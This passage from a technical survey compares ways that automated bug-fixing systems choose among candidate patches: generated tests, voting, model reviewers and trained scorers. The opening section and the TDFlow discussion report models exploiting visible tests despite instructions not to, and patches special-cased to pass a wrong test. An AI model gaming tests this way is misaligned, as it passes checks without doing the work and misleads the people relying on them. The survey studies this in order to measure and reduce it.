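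Telling a model to ignore visible tests may do little to stop it from using them. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) found that models scored higher when the prompt contained tests, even when they were told not to use them. Some of that gain could be legitimate, since tests also clarify what a task requires.

### What this implies for generated tests

In most of these studies, the researchers or the project supplied the tests. Nobody appears to have measured how often systems that select patches with model-written tests choose special-cased ones, so the rate has to be inferred from how each system works.

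If the model writes its patches without seeing the tests, as in Agentless, the closest comparison is the hidden-test condition in ImpossibleBench, where cheating almost disappeared. But a patch can still special-case a test the model hasn't seen, because generated tests often reuse the example in the bug report, which the model has also read. For example, a patch that handles only "Ada Lovelace" with two spaces would pass Test 1.

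The risk is higher when the model revises a patch against a test, as in CodeMonkeys. A generated test with a wrong expected result then resembles a one-off test in ImpossibleBench, since no correct patch can pass it. The model is allowed to correct its own test, which the models in ImpossibleBench could not legitimately do. But in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, the model seldom corrected the test in the revisions that succeeded.

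Selection can favour overfitted patches even when nothing is deliberately exploiting the tests. GenProg, for example, kept patches that deleted code because they passed. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) studied the sets of possible patches that two later repair tools search. There was typically at most one correct patch per defect, while wrong patches that passed all the tests were usually orders of magnitude more common. If one correct patch and 100 wrong ones pass, a random pick is wrong about 99 percent of the time. Language models produce a much better pool of candidates, but filtering by tests still keeps any wrong patch that passes.

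Ranking by tests passed can also favor an overfitted patch. Suppose a system makes ten attempts at the `initials` bug, each with a patch and a test. Nine patches and nine tests are correct. The tenth test wrongly expects "A.L." for "Ada Lovelace" with two spaces, and the model has revised the tenth patch to return "A.L." for exactly that text. The tenth patch handles all other names correctly, and no other test uses that text, so it passes all ten tests and ranks above the correct patches, which pass nine each.

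| Patches | Nine correct tests | Test that expects "A.L." | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 correct | pass | fail | 9 |
| 1 special-cased | pass | pass | 10 |

Choosing the patch that passes the most tests selects the only wrong one, which passes 10 tests while the nine correct patches pass 9 each. CodeT multiplies the number of tests passed by the number of patches that pass those same tests. It would select a correct patch, by 81 (9 × 9) to 10 (10 × 1), because only one patch contains the special case. More attempts make such a patch more likely to appear, as with other wrong patches that pass the tests.

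## What makes generated tests better at telling patches apart?

A generated test can fail to separate a correct patch from a wrong one if it misses the problem in the issue, expects a wrong result, or uses inputs on which both patches behave the same. It can also fail by repeating the wrong patch's misreading of the issue, which has proved the hardest of these errors to correct.

### Running the tests on trial patches

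A system can't run a new test on the correct fix, but it can run the test on patches that a model has written. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) uses such patches to choose one test out of ten. Its system, e-Otter++, which also wrote the tests in the overfitting study from the previous section, works in four steps.

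1. **Write ten tests.** The model receives ten different prompts. Five vary how much information it gets about the relevant code, and five rewrite the issue, for example by removing code snippets that might mislead it.
2. **Repair them.** The system runs each test on the original code. A model reads the output and decides whether the test fails for the reason given in the issue. If not, the model revises the test, up to ten times.
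3. **Run them on patches.** The system takes the five most common of the 40 patches that Agentless wrote for the issue. It keeps the tests that fail on the original code and pass on at least one patch. If there are none, it keeps all ten.
4. **Choose one.** It prefers tests that fail because a result is wrong over tests that crash. Among those left, it picks the one that runs the largest share of the lines the patches change.

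With Claude 3.7 Sonnet on TDD-Bench Verified, the chosen test was fail-to-pass for 63.0 percent of tasks, compared with 47.4 percent without the patches. At least one of the ten tests was fail-to-pass for 71.7 percent of tasks, so the selector usually chose a fail-to-pass test when there was one. The judgement in step 2 is less reliable. When Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-4o the developers' own tests, it classified 128 of 449 as failing for the wrong reason.

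Step 3 improves the choice among patches less than it appears to, because removing a test that no patch passes doesn't change a ranking by tests passed. Toxic tests harm the ranking, and a toxic test stays in if even one wrong patch among the five passes it. The step mainly helps systems that rely on a single test or reject every patch that fails a test.

Ahmed and colleagues also used their tests to reject patches from leading systems on SWE-bench Verified. The top system used Claude Opus 4, and 74.2 percent of its patches were correct before filtering. Filtering with the tests from Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised this to 78.8 percent among the remaining patches and kept 72.6 percent of the correct ones. These figures imply that about 56 percent of the wrong patches also survived, so surviving the filter multiplied the odds that a patch was correct by only about 1.3.

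*Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) presents ConVerTest, a method for reducing wrong expected results in tests for short programs. The model first writes tests without expected results, then completes each one several times, and the system keeps the most common version. This removes occasional mistakes, but not those the model makes consistently.

The model also writes several programs and checks each one by answering its own questions about it. ConVerTest groups the programs by the tests they pass and scores the groups with CodeT's formula, including the square root. It then treats a program from the top group as correct and discards every test that program fails. The researchers report that the method raised the share of valid tests by up to 39 percent over the baselines.

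The remaining tests can't show whether the chosen program is right, because the system has discarded every test that program fails. In the squaring example from the section on ranking, suppose the system had wrongly chosen the program that doubles its input. It would have discarded "3 → 9", the only test the doubling program fails. That program would then pass all four remaining tests, while the squaring programs would pass only two.

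Judging tests by patches and patches by tests is circular, because a pass shows only that a test and a patch agree. Suppose Test 2 for `initials` has two versions, one expecting "GH" and the other an empty text. Patch B passes only the first version and Patch C only the second, and these results would be the same whichever answer were right. The system can choose the reading that is more common among its patches and tests, but it will choose wrongly if a misreading is more common. Otherwise, it needs evidence from outside the table of results.

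The same problem can affect research on generated tests. *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* used patches from Agentless, and e-Otter++ chooses its tests by running them on Agentless patches. If both used the same patches, e-Otter++ may have chosen some tests partly because they passed on the patches they were later used to judge.

### Sharing results between agents

When a patch fails a test written in the same attempt, the agent can't tell from the result whether the test or the patch is wrong. *TEX* (Gokul, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) adds results from other attempts. Four agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4, work on the same bug in parallel. Each agent writes a test and a patch, taking up to eight steps for each.

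The system then runs every test on every patch, which gives a table of 16 results. Each agent receives the results of its test on all four patches and of its patch on all four tests. A test that fails on every patch may be too strict, and a patch that fails most of the tests probably doesn't fix the bug. The agents revise their work and the system builds a new table, for three rounds in all.

At the end, the system discards tests that pass on the original code and submits the remaining test that passes on the most patches. Gokul and colleagues evaluated the tests on SWT-Bench Verified and the patches on the same 433 tasks. The table gives percentages, with the second and fourth columns averaged over the agents.

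| | Valid tests | At least one of four tests valid | Correct patches | At least one of four patches correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 77.4 | 88.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 |
| Round 1 | 84.1 | 88.7 | 58.9 | 67.7 |
| Round 2 | 84.1 | 88.9 | 59.4 | 67.8 |
| Round 3 | 84.4 | 89.2 | 59.8 | 67.9 |
| Test chosen by passes | 86.4 | – | – | – |

Test writing improved by 9.0 points, 7.0 from the feedback and 2.0 from choosing among the four final tests. The resulting score of 86.4 percent is well above ReProAgent's 70.30 percent on the same benchmark and slightly above the 84.0 percent that Gokul and colleagues cite for the closed-source L\*Agent v1. An agent that wrote only tests scored 71.3 percent, so also writing a fix seems to help with writing the test.

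Bug fixing improved by only 2.0 points. The share of tasks with at least one correct patch didn't rise, so the feedback seems to have helped some agents fix only bugs that another agent had already fixed. After the last round, a perfect choice among the four patches would still have scored about 8 points higher than an average patch. The table of results could be used to choose a patch, but the paper reports no score for a patch chosen this way.

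The better tests may not be much better at separating patches either, because SWT-Bench doesn't check whether a test would reject an incomplete fix.

Gokul and colleagues put the cost of running four agents for three rounds at 12 times that of a single agent. Most of the gain in test writing came in the first round, and they estimate that stopping there would save 67 percent of the cost.

Another experiment compared TEX with a version in which each agent saw only the results of its own test on its own patch. On 42 tasks, the share of valid tests under TEX rose from 58.3 percent before feedback to 66.7 percent after three rounds. With self-feedback, it reached 64.9 percent after two rounds and fell to 63.1 percent after the third. Four agents on 42 tasks write 168 tests, so the final difference is about 6 tests (112 against 106). Each version ran only once, so this difference is weak evidence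 that results from other agents caused TEX's larger gain.

Gokul and colleagues warn that if all the agents miss the same kind of bug, running their tests on one another's patches can't correct it. Choosing by agreement could even reinforce a shared mistake. This is a real risk because every attempt uses the same model and issue text, as in CodeMonkeys.

### Finding inputs on which programs differ

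*S\** (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) has a model look for inputs that distinguish two particular programs written for programming contests. CodeMonkeys' selection loop does something similar for repositories.

The model writes 16 programs and revises each one for up to two rounds, using the public examples in the problem statement. The selection then works as follows:

1. The model writes a set of inputs, and the system groups programs that give the same outputs.
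2. For each pair of groups, the system takes one program from each and asks the model for inputs on which the two should differ.
3. It runs both programs on these inputs and shows the model the actual outputs. The model picks the better program, and that program's group gains a point.
4. The system submits a random program from the group with the most points.

With four groups, this takes six comparisons. The model never has to predict an output before seeing one, so the most common error in generated tests is less likely.

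Li and colleagues compared four ways of choosing among eight programs on recent LiveCodeBench problems. "Public examples" picks at random from the programs that pass the public examples, and the other three methods start with the same filter. "Model judge" has a model compare the programs without running them on new inputs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model that wrote the programs | Public examples | Model judge | Generated tests | Separating inputs |
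|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.3 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 54.6 | 55.5 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.1 | 56.3 | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 64.3 | 68.6 | 65.9 | 69.7 |
| Average | 53.8 | 55.7 | 55.3 | 57.5 |

Separating inputs did best with every model, beating ordinary generated tests by an average of 2.2 points. The smallest margin was 0.5 points, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. Their table gives an average of 53.1 for generated tests, but the four scores in that column average 55.3. None of the four is lower than the score with public examples alone, though the researchers write that generated tests brought no improvement over those examples.

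An input on which two patches give different outputs doesn't show which patch is right. On "Grace Hopper" with a space in front, Patch B returns "GH" and Patch C returns an empty string. The model has to use the bug report to choose between them. Comparing two outputs is probably easier than working one out from scratch, but if the model treats a mistyped name as having no initials, it will choose Patch C. If both patches are wrong, one still gets a point.

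For real bugs, the right output may not be clear to people either. Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected differing patches by hand, and for most of them they couldn't decide whether the patch was correct.

Finding such inputs doesn't require a model. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (Ouyang and Chen, 2026) presents DiffCodeGen, which uses fuzzing to generate many inputs automatically, favouring those that reach new parts of the code. It then groups programs by how they behave and chooses one without further model calls. Ouyang and Chen report results as good as or better than those of earlier methods, in a fraction of the time. But DiffCodeGen doesn't compare the outputs with the problem description, so agreement among programs that share a mistake can still count in their favour.

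### Adding the project's own tests

A project's existing tests provide evidence that doesn't come from the model. Developers wrote the expected results, and the original code passes most of the tests. But a large project can have thousands of tests, many of them unrelated to the bug. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) presents TestPrune, which selects a few that are likely to be relevant.

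A model reads the issue and names the functions that probably contain the fault, then the test files that probably use them. The system runs the passing tests in those files and records which lines of the suspected functions each test executes. In one version of the method, it selects the test that executes the most lines, sets those lines aside, and repeats until no test covers any of the remaining lines. If two or three tests tie, it keeps them all. If more tie, a model chooses among them.

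The selected set was on average more than 1,000 times smaller than the full test suite, but it still ran 71 percent of the faulty lines that the full suite ran. Using it to select patches in Agentless raised the share of issues solved by a relative 9.4 to 12.9 percent, which would be about 3 to 4 percentage points for a system that solved 32 percent of issues. The additional model calls cost 2 to 5 cents per issue.

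TestPrune can't confirm that a patch fixes the bug, because it uses only regression tests. It can also miss damage outside the functions the model named. And a regression test may require the behaviour the issue asks developers to change, in which case it rejects a correct patch.

### Testing every part of the issue

A valid reproduction test may check only part of what an issue requires. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Doctor*, argue that such tests can mislead an agent while it writes its patch. They ran mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.4 on 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The agent normally writes its own reproduction test, but in three other versions it received one from a specialised system.

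| Source of the test | Bugs solved | Valid tests | Change on bugs with a valid test | Change on bugs with an invalid test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 74 | – | – | – |
| e-Otter++ | 71 | 50 | −1 | −2 |
| Issue2Test | 71 | 42 | 0 | −3 |
| AssertFlip | 73 | 70 | +2 | −3 |

The last two columns compare each version with the original agent on the same bugs. Differences of one to three bugs are too small to show that the specialised tests did harm, but the tests didn't noticeably help either, even when they were valid.

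One of the bugs, django-13512, shows how a valid test can mislead an agent. Django's admin site displayed Chinese characters in JSON fields as codes instead of readable text, both in the form for editing a record and on the record's read-only page. The test from e-Otter++ checked only the form, so the agent fixed the form, saw the test pass and submitted an incomplete patch.

Guo and colleagues then built SWE-Doctor, which lists the behaviours the issue requires and writes a test for each. It runs the tests in a debugger and records where each failure starts, how it spreads and what values the variables have. The agent receives these records instead of an instruction to make the tests pass, and checks its patch against the full list before submitting.

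Across five models, SWE-Doctor solved an average of 75.7 percent of the bugs from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7 percent for mini-SWE-agent. On harder bugs from SWE-bench Pro, it solved 59.4 percent, compared with 50.5 percent for mini-SWE-agent. In a smaller experiment on 50 issues from Pro, the full system solved 28. It solved 24 without the debugging step, and 23 or 24 with tests from one of the other three systems in place of its own.

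These experiments concern writing patches, so they don't measure how well such tests choose among finished ones. In the Django example, a second test for the read-only page would reject the incomplete patch, and the same should hold whenever a patch fixes only part of an issue. But each additional test could also reject a correct patch, and the model that lists the requirements may misread the issue.

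### Training models to write better tests

The methods so far use whatever tests a model already writes, but training can change the tests themselves. CURE, Wang and colleagues' method from the first section, rewards tests that accept correct programs and reject incorrect ones. *SWEPatchTest* applies a similar standard to bugs in real projects, using its benchmark's measures to choose training examples.

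They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on records of agents fixing bugs. In three further versions, they added records of DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing tests. The first used records whose tests recognised the reference patch. The second used the same amount of data from the same pool, but chosen by how well the tests accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones. The third used twice as many records chosen that way. None of the projects used for training appear in the benchmarks.

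The table gives percentages, and the repair score is the average of four runs on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training data | Reference recognition | Wrong rejection | Correct acceptance | Joint rate | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing only | 8.89 | 20.75 | 25.28 | 1.29 | 67.53 |
| Plus tests chosen by reference recognition | 39.26 | 59.00 | 43.98 | 2.26 | 69.47 |
| Plus tests chosen by patch discrimination | 40.39 | 64.37 | 50.27 | 3.23 | 70.24 |
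| Plus twice as many of these | 41.20 | 72.14 | 51.62 | 3.88 | 71.84 |

With equal amounts of data, choosing examples by patch discrimination improved every measure. The tests rejected more wrong patches and also accepted more correct ones, which a test writer that had just become stricter or more lenient could not do. The joint rate rose from 2.26 to 3.23 percent, or from 14 to 20 of 619 tasks. Repair improved by 0.77 points, or about four tasks out of 500.

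The researchers tested the joint rates for significance against the model trained only on bug fixing. The gains were significant for both versions trained on examples chosen by patch discrimination (p = 0.008 and p = 0.001), but not for the version trained on examples chosen by reference recognition (p = 0.146). They didn't test the two ways of choosing examples directly against each other, so these results don't establish that either is better. They report no significance test for the repair scores.

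Adding any test-writing data affected repair more than the researchers' method of choosing it did. The best version had a joint rate of 3.88 percent, compared with 9.21 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The method also relies on official tests to label the training patches as correct or incorrect, so the model may learn those tests' errors.

### How much could better tests gain?

*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) estimated this by giving a repair system the human-written official tests for SWE-bench Verified. The system proposes a patch and runs the tests. For each failing test, an agent with a debugger investigates the cause and writes a report, and the system uses the reports to write another patch. It repeats this up to ten times. If no patch passes every test, it submits the one that passes the most reproduction tests without breaking a regression test.

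With GPT-5 writing the patches, TDFlow solved 94.3 percent of the tasks when it had the official tests and 68.0 percent when it had to use tests written by Claude Sonnet 4. The patch writer couldn't correct a generated test, so if a test was wrong, the system still tried to write a patch that passed it. Using generated tests also raised the cost per task from $1.01 to $4.12, partly because the system spent more trying to satisfy them.

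The gap of 26 points probably overstates what better generated tests could achieve. The system was given the same tests that determined its score, and some check for requirements that aren't in the issue. Han and colleagues also could not run 45 of the 500 tasks. Special-casing explains little of the result. Three programmers inspected 800 runs with official tests, including 300 on SWE-bench Lite, and found only seven cases of cheating, which the researchers counted as failures.

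TDFlow solved 93.3 percent of the tasks for which all the generated tests were valid, close to its rate with the official tests. Han and colleagues conclude that it doesn't matter who writes a test as long as it is valid. However, bugs for which a model writes only valid tests are probably also easier to fix.

The benefit of good tests also depends on the system that uses them. In the experiment described in the previous section, an older model with a simpler revision loop solved only slightly more tasks when it had the official tests. A system that only chooses among finished patches is limited by its oracle ceiling, which for CodeMonkeys was about 12 points above its actual score.

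## Do generated tests choose better than voting or model judges?

Better tests can bring a system closer to the oracle ceiling, but it can also choose a patch without generated tests. The simplest way is to convert the patches to a standard form and take a majority vote, which is the last step of Agentless. In *Trae Achieves #1 on SWE-bench Verified*, Gao and Tian (2025) describe how Trae, a coding tool from ByteDance, applies each patch to the project, parses the resulting code into a syntax tree and strips the comments, so differences in layout don't count. Voting takes almost no compute, but correct fixes that work in different ways still split the vote.

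Another option is to have a model read the patches. *Diversity Empowers Intelligence* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a reviewer called DEI, which receives the issue, the related code, and the changed code before and after the patch. It explains the issue and the related code, then whether the patch changes the right place, fixes the problem and conflicts with other code, and then scores the patch from 1 to 10. The system repeats the scoring and picks the patch with the highest average, without running any code. On SWE-bench Lite, a group of open-source agents solved 26.6 percent of issues on average, and 54.3 percent of issues were solved by at least one agent. Choosing among their patches with DEI solved 34.3 percent, which closes 28 percent of the gap between those two figures.

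Trae first discards patches that fail the project's regression tests, unless every patch fails, and takes a majority vote among those left. A selector agent, which can run commands, then checks whether the winning patch behaves as expected. If the check is inconclusive, Trae removes duplicate patches, has several selector agents each vote for one, and chooses the patch with the most votes.

Gao and Tian had first tried a simpler selector, in which OpenAI's o1 picked a patch after the regression tests. It did best with five or six candidates and did worse with eight or nine than with three or four, even though the oracle ceiling kept rising.

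The last alternative is a scorer, a model trained on past attempts labelled correct or incorrect. It reads a patch, usually with the record of how the agent wrote it, and estimates the probability that the patch is correct.

### Why published scores can't settle the question

Each system chooses from its own patches, so its score depends on the patches as well as the selector. Trae scored 70.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified in May 2025 without generated tests, while R2E-Gym (described below) scored 51.0 percent with them. But R2E-Gym had a correct patch for only 64.4 percent of the issues, so it would have scored lower than Trae even with a perfect selector.

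A fair comparison requires every selector to choose from the same patches. Agentless did better on its own patches when tests filtered them before the vote, and CodeMonkeys did best when it combined generated tests with a model's choice.

### R2E-Gym: tests, a scorer, and both

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with a trained scorer. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, to write patches, another to write tests and a third to score attempts.

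The testing agent was trained on 2,203 records of Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing tests. It can search the project, read existing tests and run its own, and it writes a script of ten tests that cover different inputs and edge cases. For the patches that pass the most regression tests, the test score is the number of generated tests each one passes. All other patches score zero.

The scorer was trained on 5,700 attempts, half of them correct. Its input is the issue, the patch and the full record of the attempt, including the agent's reasoning, commands and their output. It answers "yes" or "no" to whether the patch is correct, and the score is the probability it assigns to "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

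To combine the two, the researchers add the scores, but only for the *n* patches that the scorer rates highest. If patch *k* passes *t<sub>k</sub>* generated tests and the scorer gives it *e<sub>k</sub>*, its total is

$$s_k = \begin{cases} e_k + t_k & \text{if } e_k \text{ is among the } n \text{ highest} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The regression tests then apply only to this shortlist. In an invented example, three of four patches make the shortlist, and all three pass the same regression tests.

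| | Generated tests passed | Scorer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 8 | 0.30 | 8.30 |
| Patch 2 | 8 | 0.85 | 8.85 |
| Patch 3 | 7 | 0.95 | 7.95 |
| Patch 4 | 9 | 0.05 | not on the shortlist |

Patch 2 wins. The scorer's number is at most 1, so on the shortlist it mainly breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of tests. It also removes Patch 4, which passes the most tests but gets a low score.

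Jain and colleagues tested all three selectors on the same 26 patches for each SWE-bench Verified issue. The last column shows how much of the gap between a single attempt and the oracle ceiling each selector closes.

| Selector | Issues solved (%) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 34.4 | 0% |
| Trained scorer | 42.8 | 28% |
| Regression and generated tests | 43.7 | 31% |
| Both | 51.0 | 55% |
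| Oracle ceiling | 64.4 | 100% |

The tests and the scorer performed less than a point apart, but combining them gained almost as much as the sum of their separate gains. The researchers attribute this to the two methods having different weaknesses. For most issues, fewer than 20 percent of the generated tests separated the best-scoring correct patch from the best-scoring wrong one, so many patches tied. On some issues, up to 10 percent of the tests were toxic. The scorer rarely produces ties, but the agent's description of its work can skew the scores. When the scorer rated one wrong SymPy patch as correct, its attention was highest on the agent's statements that it had reproduced the issue and that the fix worked.

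The evidence that the scorer is weak is less clear than the evidence about the tests. A scorer trained on patches alone solved only 37.6 percent, while a version that apparently left out only the agent's reasoning solved 41.4 percent. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from removing the rest of the record, which includes useful facts such as the output of the agent's own tests. The researchers, however, take the 37.6 percent result as a sign that the scorer relies heavily on the agent's reasoning.

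Generated tests also account for only part of the improvement in the combined result. Adding regression tests to the scorer raised the score from 42.9 to 47.4 percent, and adding the generated tests raised it another 3.6 points, or about 18 issues, to 51.0 percent. With tests from Agentless instead of the trained testing agent, the combined score was 48.8 percent.

### A scorer that beat the tests

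Later results favour a trained scorer more strongly. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained one on about 100,000 attempts and compared it with older selectors, using 32 attempts per issue on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the percentage of issues solved with patches from two Alibaba models. Two of the selectors are improved versions of R2E-Gym's tests and scorer from DeepSWE, a coding agent (not the benchmark of the same name mentioned earlier).

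| Selector | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 51.6 | 67.0 |
| Agentless-style tests | 52.6 | 65.0 |
| DeepSWE tests | 54.6 | 67.6 |
| SWE-Gym scorer | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| DeepSWE scorer | 53.2 | 66.2 |
| SWE-RM scorer | 62.0 | 74.6 |

With the stronger model, choosing by Agentless-style tests did worse than submitting a single attempt. The difference is only about ten issues and may be chance, but the tests clearly weren't much help. One possible reason is that a stronger model's wrong patches are harder to catch, as Iyengar found for short programs. The result also depends on which model writes the tests, and a stronger one might have done better.

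The two older scorers did worse than DeepSWE's tests, so the table doesn't show that scorers are better in general. SWE-RM was trained on far more data than SWE-Gym's scorer, which was trained on 2,636 attempts, and SWE-RM also accepts much longer records. Shum and colleagues found that only 12.5 percent of attempts fit within 32,000 tokens, the limit of SWE-Gym's scorer. Their own scorer achieved 67.4 percent with that limit and 74.4 percent with a limit of 256,000 tokens. SWE-Gym's scorer may therefore have done poorly partly because most records were too long for it. That doesn't explain the result for DeepSWE's scorer, since most records fit within its limit of 76,000 tokens.

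Scorers trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts sometimes made worse choices when given more candidate patches, because a single wrong patch with a mistakenly high score can be selected over correct ones.

If a scorer's probabilities are accurate, a system can also use them to decide when to submit nothing. Shum and colleagues measured this accuracy by grouping attempts with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share of its attempts that were correct. On Qwen3-Coder-Max's attempts, the average difference was about 5 percentage points for SWE-RM and 28 for SWE-Gym's scorer. The number of tests a patch passes doesn't directly give the probability that the patch is correct, because it depends on how many of the tests are valid.

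SWE-RM chooses patches without running code, but its training depended on tests. The researchers labelled each attempt by running the tests that came with the task, so the scorer may have learned from errors in those tests. To limit this, they dropped tasks that no attempt had solved, since the tests for those tasks were often too strict. They didn't combine SWE-RM with generated tests to choose patches, so it isn't known whether generated tests would still improve the choices of a scorer this good.

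### When several attempts make the same mistake

Voting relies on correct attempts agreeing more often than wrong ones. Suppose ten attempts at the `initials` bug produce seven copies of Patch A, which replaces pairs of spaces, and three correct patches that each use a different method. The vote selects Patch A by seven to one. A test using a name that starts with a single space would reject all seven copies and keep the three correct patches.

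In *EGSS*, Mao, Lei and colleagues (2026) use the term "consensus error" for when several attempts converge on the same plausible but wrong fix. They argue that majority votes and groups of model reviewers are vulnerable to it, but don't report how often it happens.

An agent using Kimi-K2-Instruct, an open model from Moonshot AI, wrote and ran tests to check its own work in 440 of 500 attempts on SWE-bench Verified. Its final patch was still wrong in 157 of those 440 attempts (36 percent).

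EGSS therefore combines the testing done in different attempts. One agent reads the project's code and the debugging steps from all the attempts, then writes a single test file. Another runs this file on every patch, and the system keeps the patches that pass a set share of the tests. If several remain, three models each choose one and the majority wins.

Mao and colleagues compared this with a judge agent that evaluates each patch separately, followed by a similar vote. The table gives the percentage of issues solved with eight candidate patches. EGSS's own way of producing patches is "guided search", in which the agent tries several continuations at steps where the model's choice of tool is uncertain.

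| Source of the patches | Judge, then vote | Shared tests, then vote | Oracle ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2, separate attempts | 66.4 | 67.6 | 74.2 |
| Kimi-K2, guided search | 70.0 | 72.2 | 78.8 |
| GLM-4.6, separate attempts | 68.2 | 70.4 | 76.6 |
| GLM-4.6, guided search | 71.0 | 74.6 | 79.6 |

The shared tests also did better with four and six candidates, and their lead across all twelve comparisons ranged from 1.2 to 3.6 points. This consistency is more convincing than any single margin, especially since the paper gives two different scores (68.4 and 70.6 percent) for Kimi-K2 with guided search and four candidates.

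The judge agent could also write its own tests, and both methods ended with models choosing a patch, so the comparison doesn't fully separate tests from model judgment. The results suggest that testing every patch with the same combined tests works better than judging each one separately. They don't show that the gain came from catching consensus errors. If all the attempts are based on a misreading of the issue, the combined tests may reflect it too.

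### Do tests help within a single attempt?

Agents often write tests even when nobody plans to use them to select patches. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied how six models use such tests on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The models ran in mini-SWE-agent, whose instructions recommend testing edge cases but leave the details to the model.

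| Model | Attempts with a new test file (%) | Issues solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4 | 71.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6 | 63.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4 | 60.0 |

GPT-5.2 hardly ever wrote a test file and still came close to the top. The count leaves out existing tests and short checks typed directly into the command line, so GPT-5.2 may have tested in those ways instead.

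Most of the files were closer to debugging scripts than to tests. Across the other five models, the files contained 44,196 statements that print a value from the running program, but only 8,796 assertions, which check a condition and fail if it is false. More than half of the assertions required one exact result. Depending on the model, 4 to 9 percent accepted a range or an approximate value, or checked for an expected error.

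Chen and colleagues then ran the same issues again with new instructions for four models, asking two to write at least one new test file and the other two to write none. The models switched from writing no test file to writing at least one, or the reverse, on 37 to 93 percent of issues.

| Model | New instruction | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
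| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in issues solved is statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the tests were useless. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so going without test files could substantially reduce the number of issues solved. Each model also ran only once per instruction, and some of the original runs used a different version of the agent. The effect on token use is clearer, since Kimi K2 Thinking used about half as many input tokens without test files.

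The study examines how an agent uses tests within one attempt to understand and repair its own patch. It doesn't measure whether tests help to choose among finished patches, and a test that does little during an attempt could still help a lot with that choice. However, two of the study's findings are relevant to selection.

A system can't just collect the agents' leftover scripts and count how many each patch passes. A script that only prints values finishes without an error on any patch that doesn't crash, so it can't separate a wrong answer from a right one. The system has to compare the printed values or turn them into assertions. In EGSS, an agent writes a proper test file from the debugging steps.

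Second, two attempts can solve different issues. GPT-5.2 solved 359 issues under each instruction, but each run solved 27 that the other did not. A perfect selector choosing between the two runs would have solved 386 issues, a gain of 27 from one extra attempt.

### Which selector to use when

Generated tests need a working copy of the project. Without one, a patch can still be chosen by a vote, a reviewer such as DEI, or a trained scorer. The scorer is also weaker in this case, because agents that can't run code leave records without test results. When it was given only the patches, the ones chosen by R2E-Gym's scorer solved 37.6 percent of issues, only about 3 points more than a single attempt.

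Tests are most useful when the issue says exactly what the program should do, such as which output a given input should produce. If the issue leaves details open, a generated test may be too strict. A reviewer can accept any reasonable reading, so it is probably better for vague issues, although none of these studies compares selectors on clear and vague issues separately.

The best selection method also depends on the mix of candidates. Voting is enough when most attempts produce the same correct fix. When correct patches are rare or differ from one another, voting fails, but a test that separates correct patches from incorrect ones can still identify a single correct patch. If the candidates behave alike on every test, a scorer or reviewer has to break the tie. With many candidates, scoring each patch separately or shortening the list first is safer, since the simple selector that Gao and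 Tian tried got worse with more than six candidates. Trae uses patches from different models, which are less likely to share a mistake.

Cost depends first on the number of attempts. In *SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026), ten separate attempts cost between $1.52 and $2.93 per issue, depending on the model and the agent. Voting adds almost nothing to that cost. A scorer such as SWE-RM produces only one token per patch, but it has to read the whole record of the attempt, and training it requires thousands of labelled attempts. Generated tests need no such training, but the system has to write them and run them on every patch.

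Once there are enough patches, generating more tests can help more than generating more patches. With R2E-Gym's combined selector, increasing the number of patches from 16 to 21 raised the score from 47.6 to 48.4 percent. Keeping 16 patches and running the testing agent five more times raised it to 49.3 percent, and a run of the testing agent usually takes considerably less compute than generating another patch.
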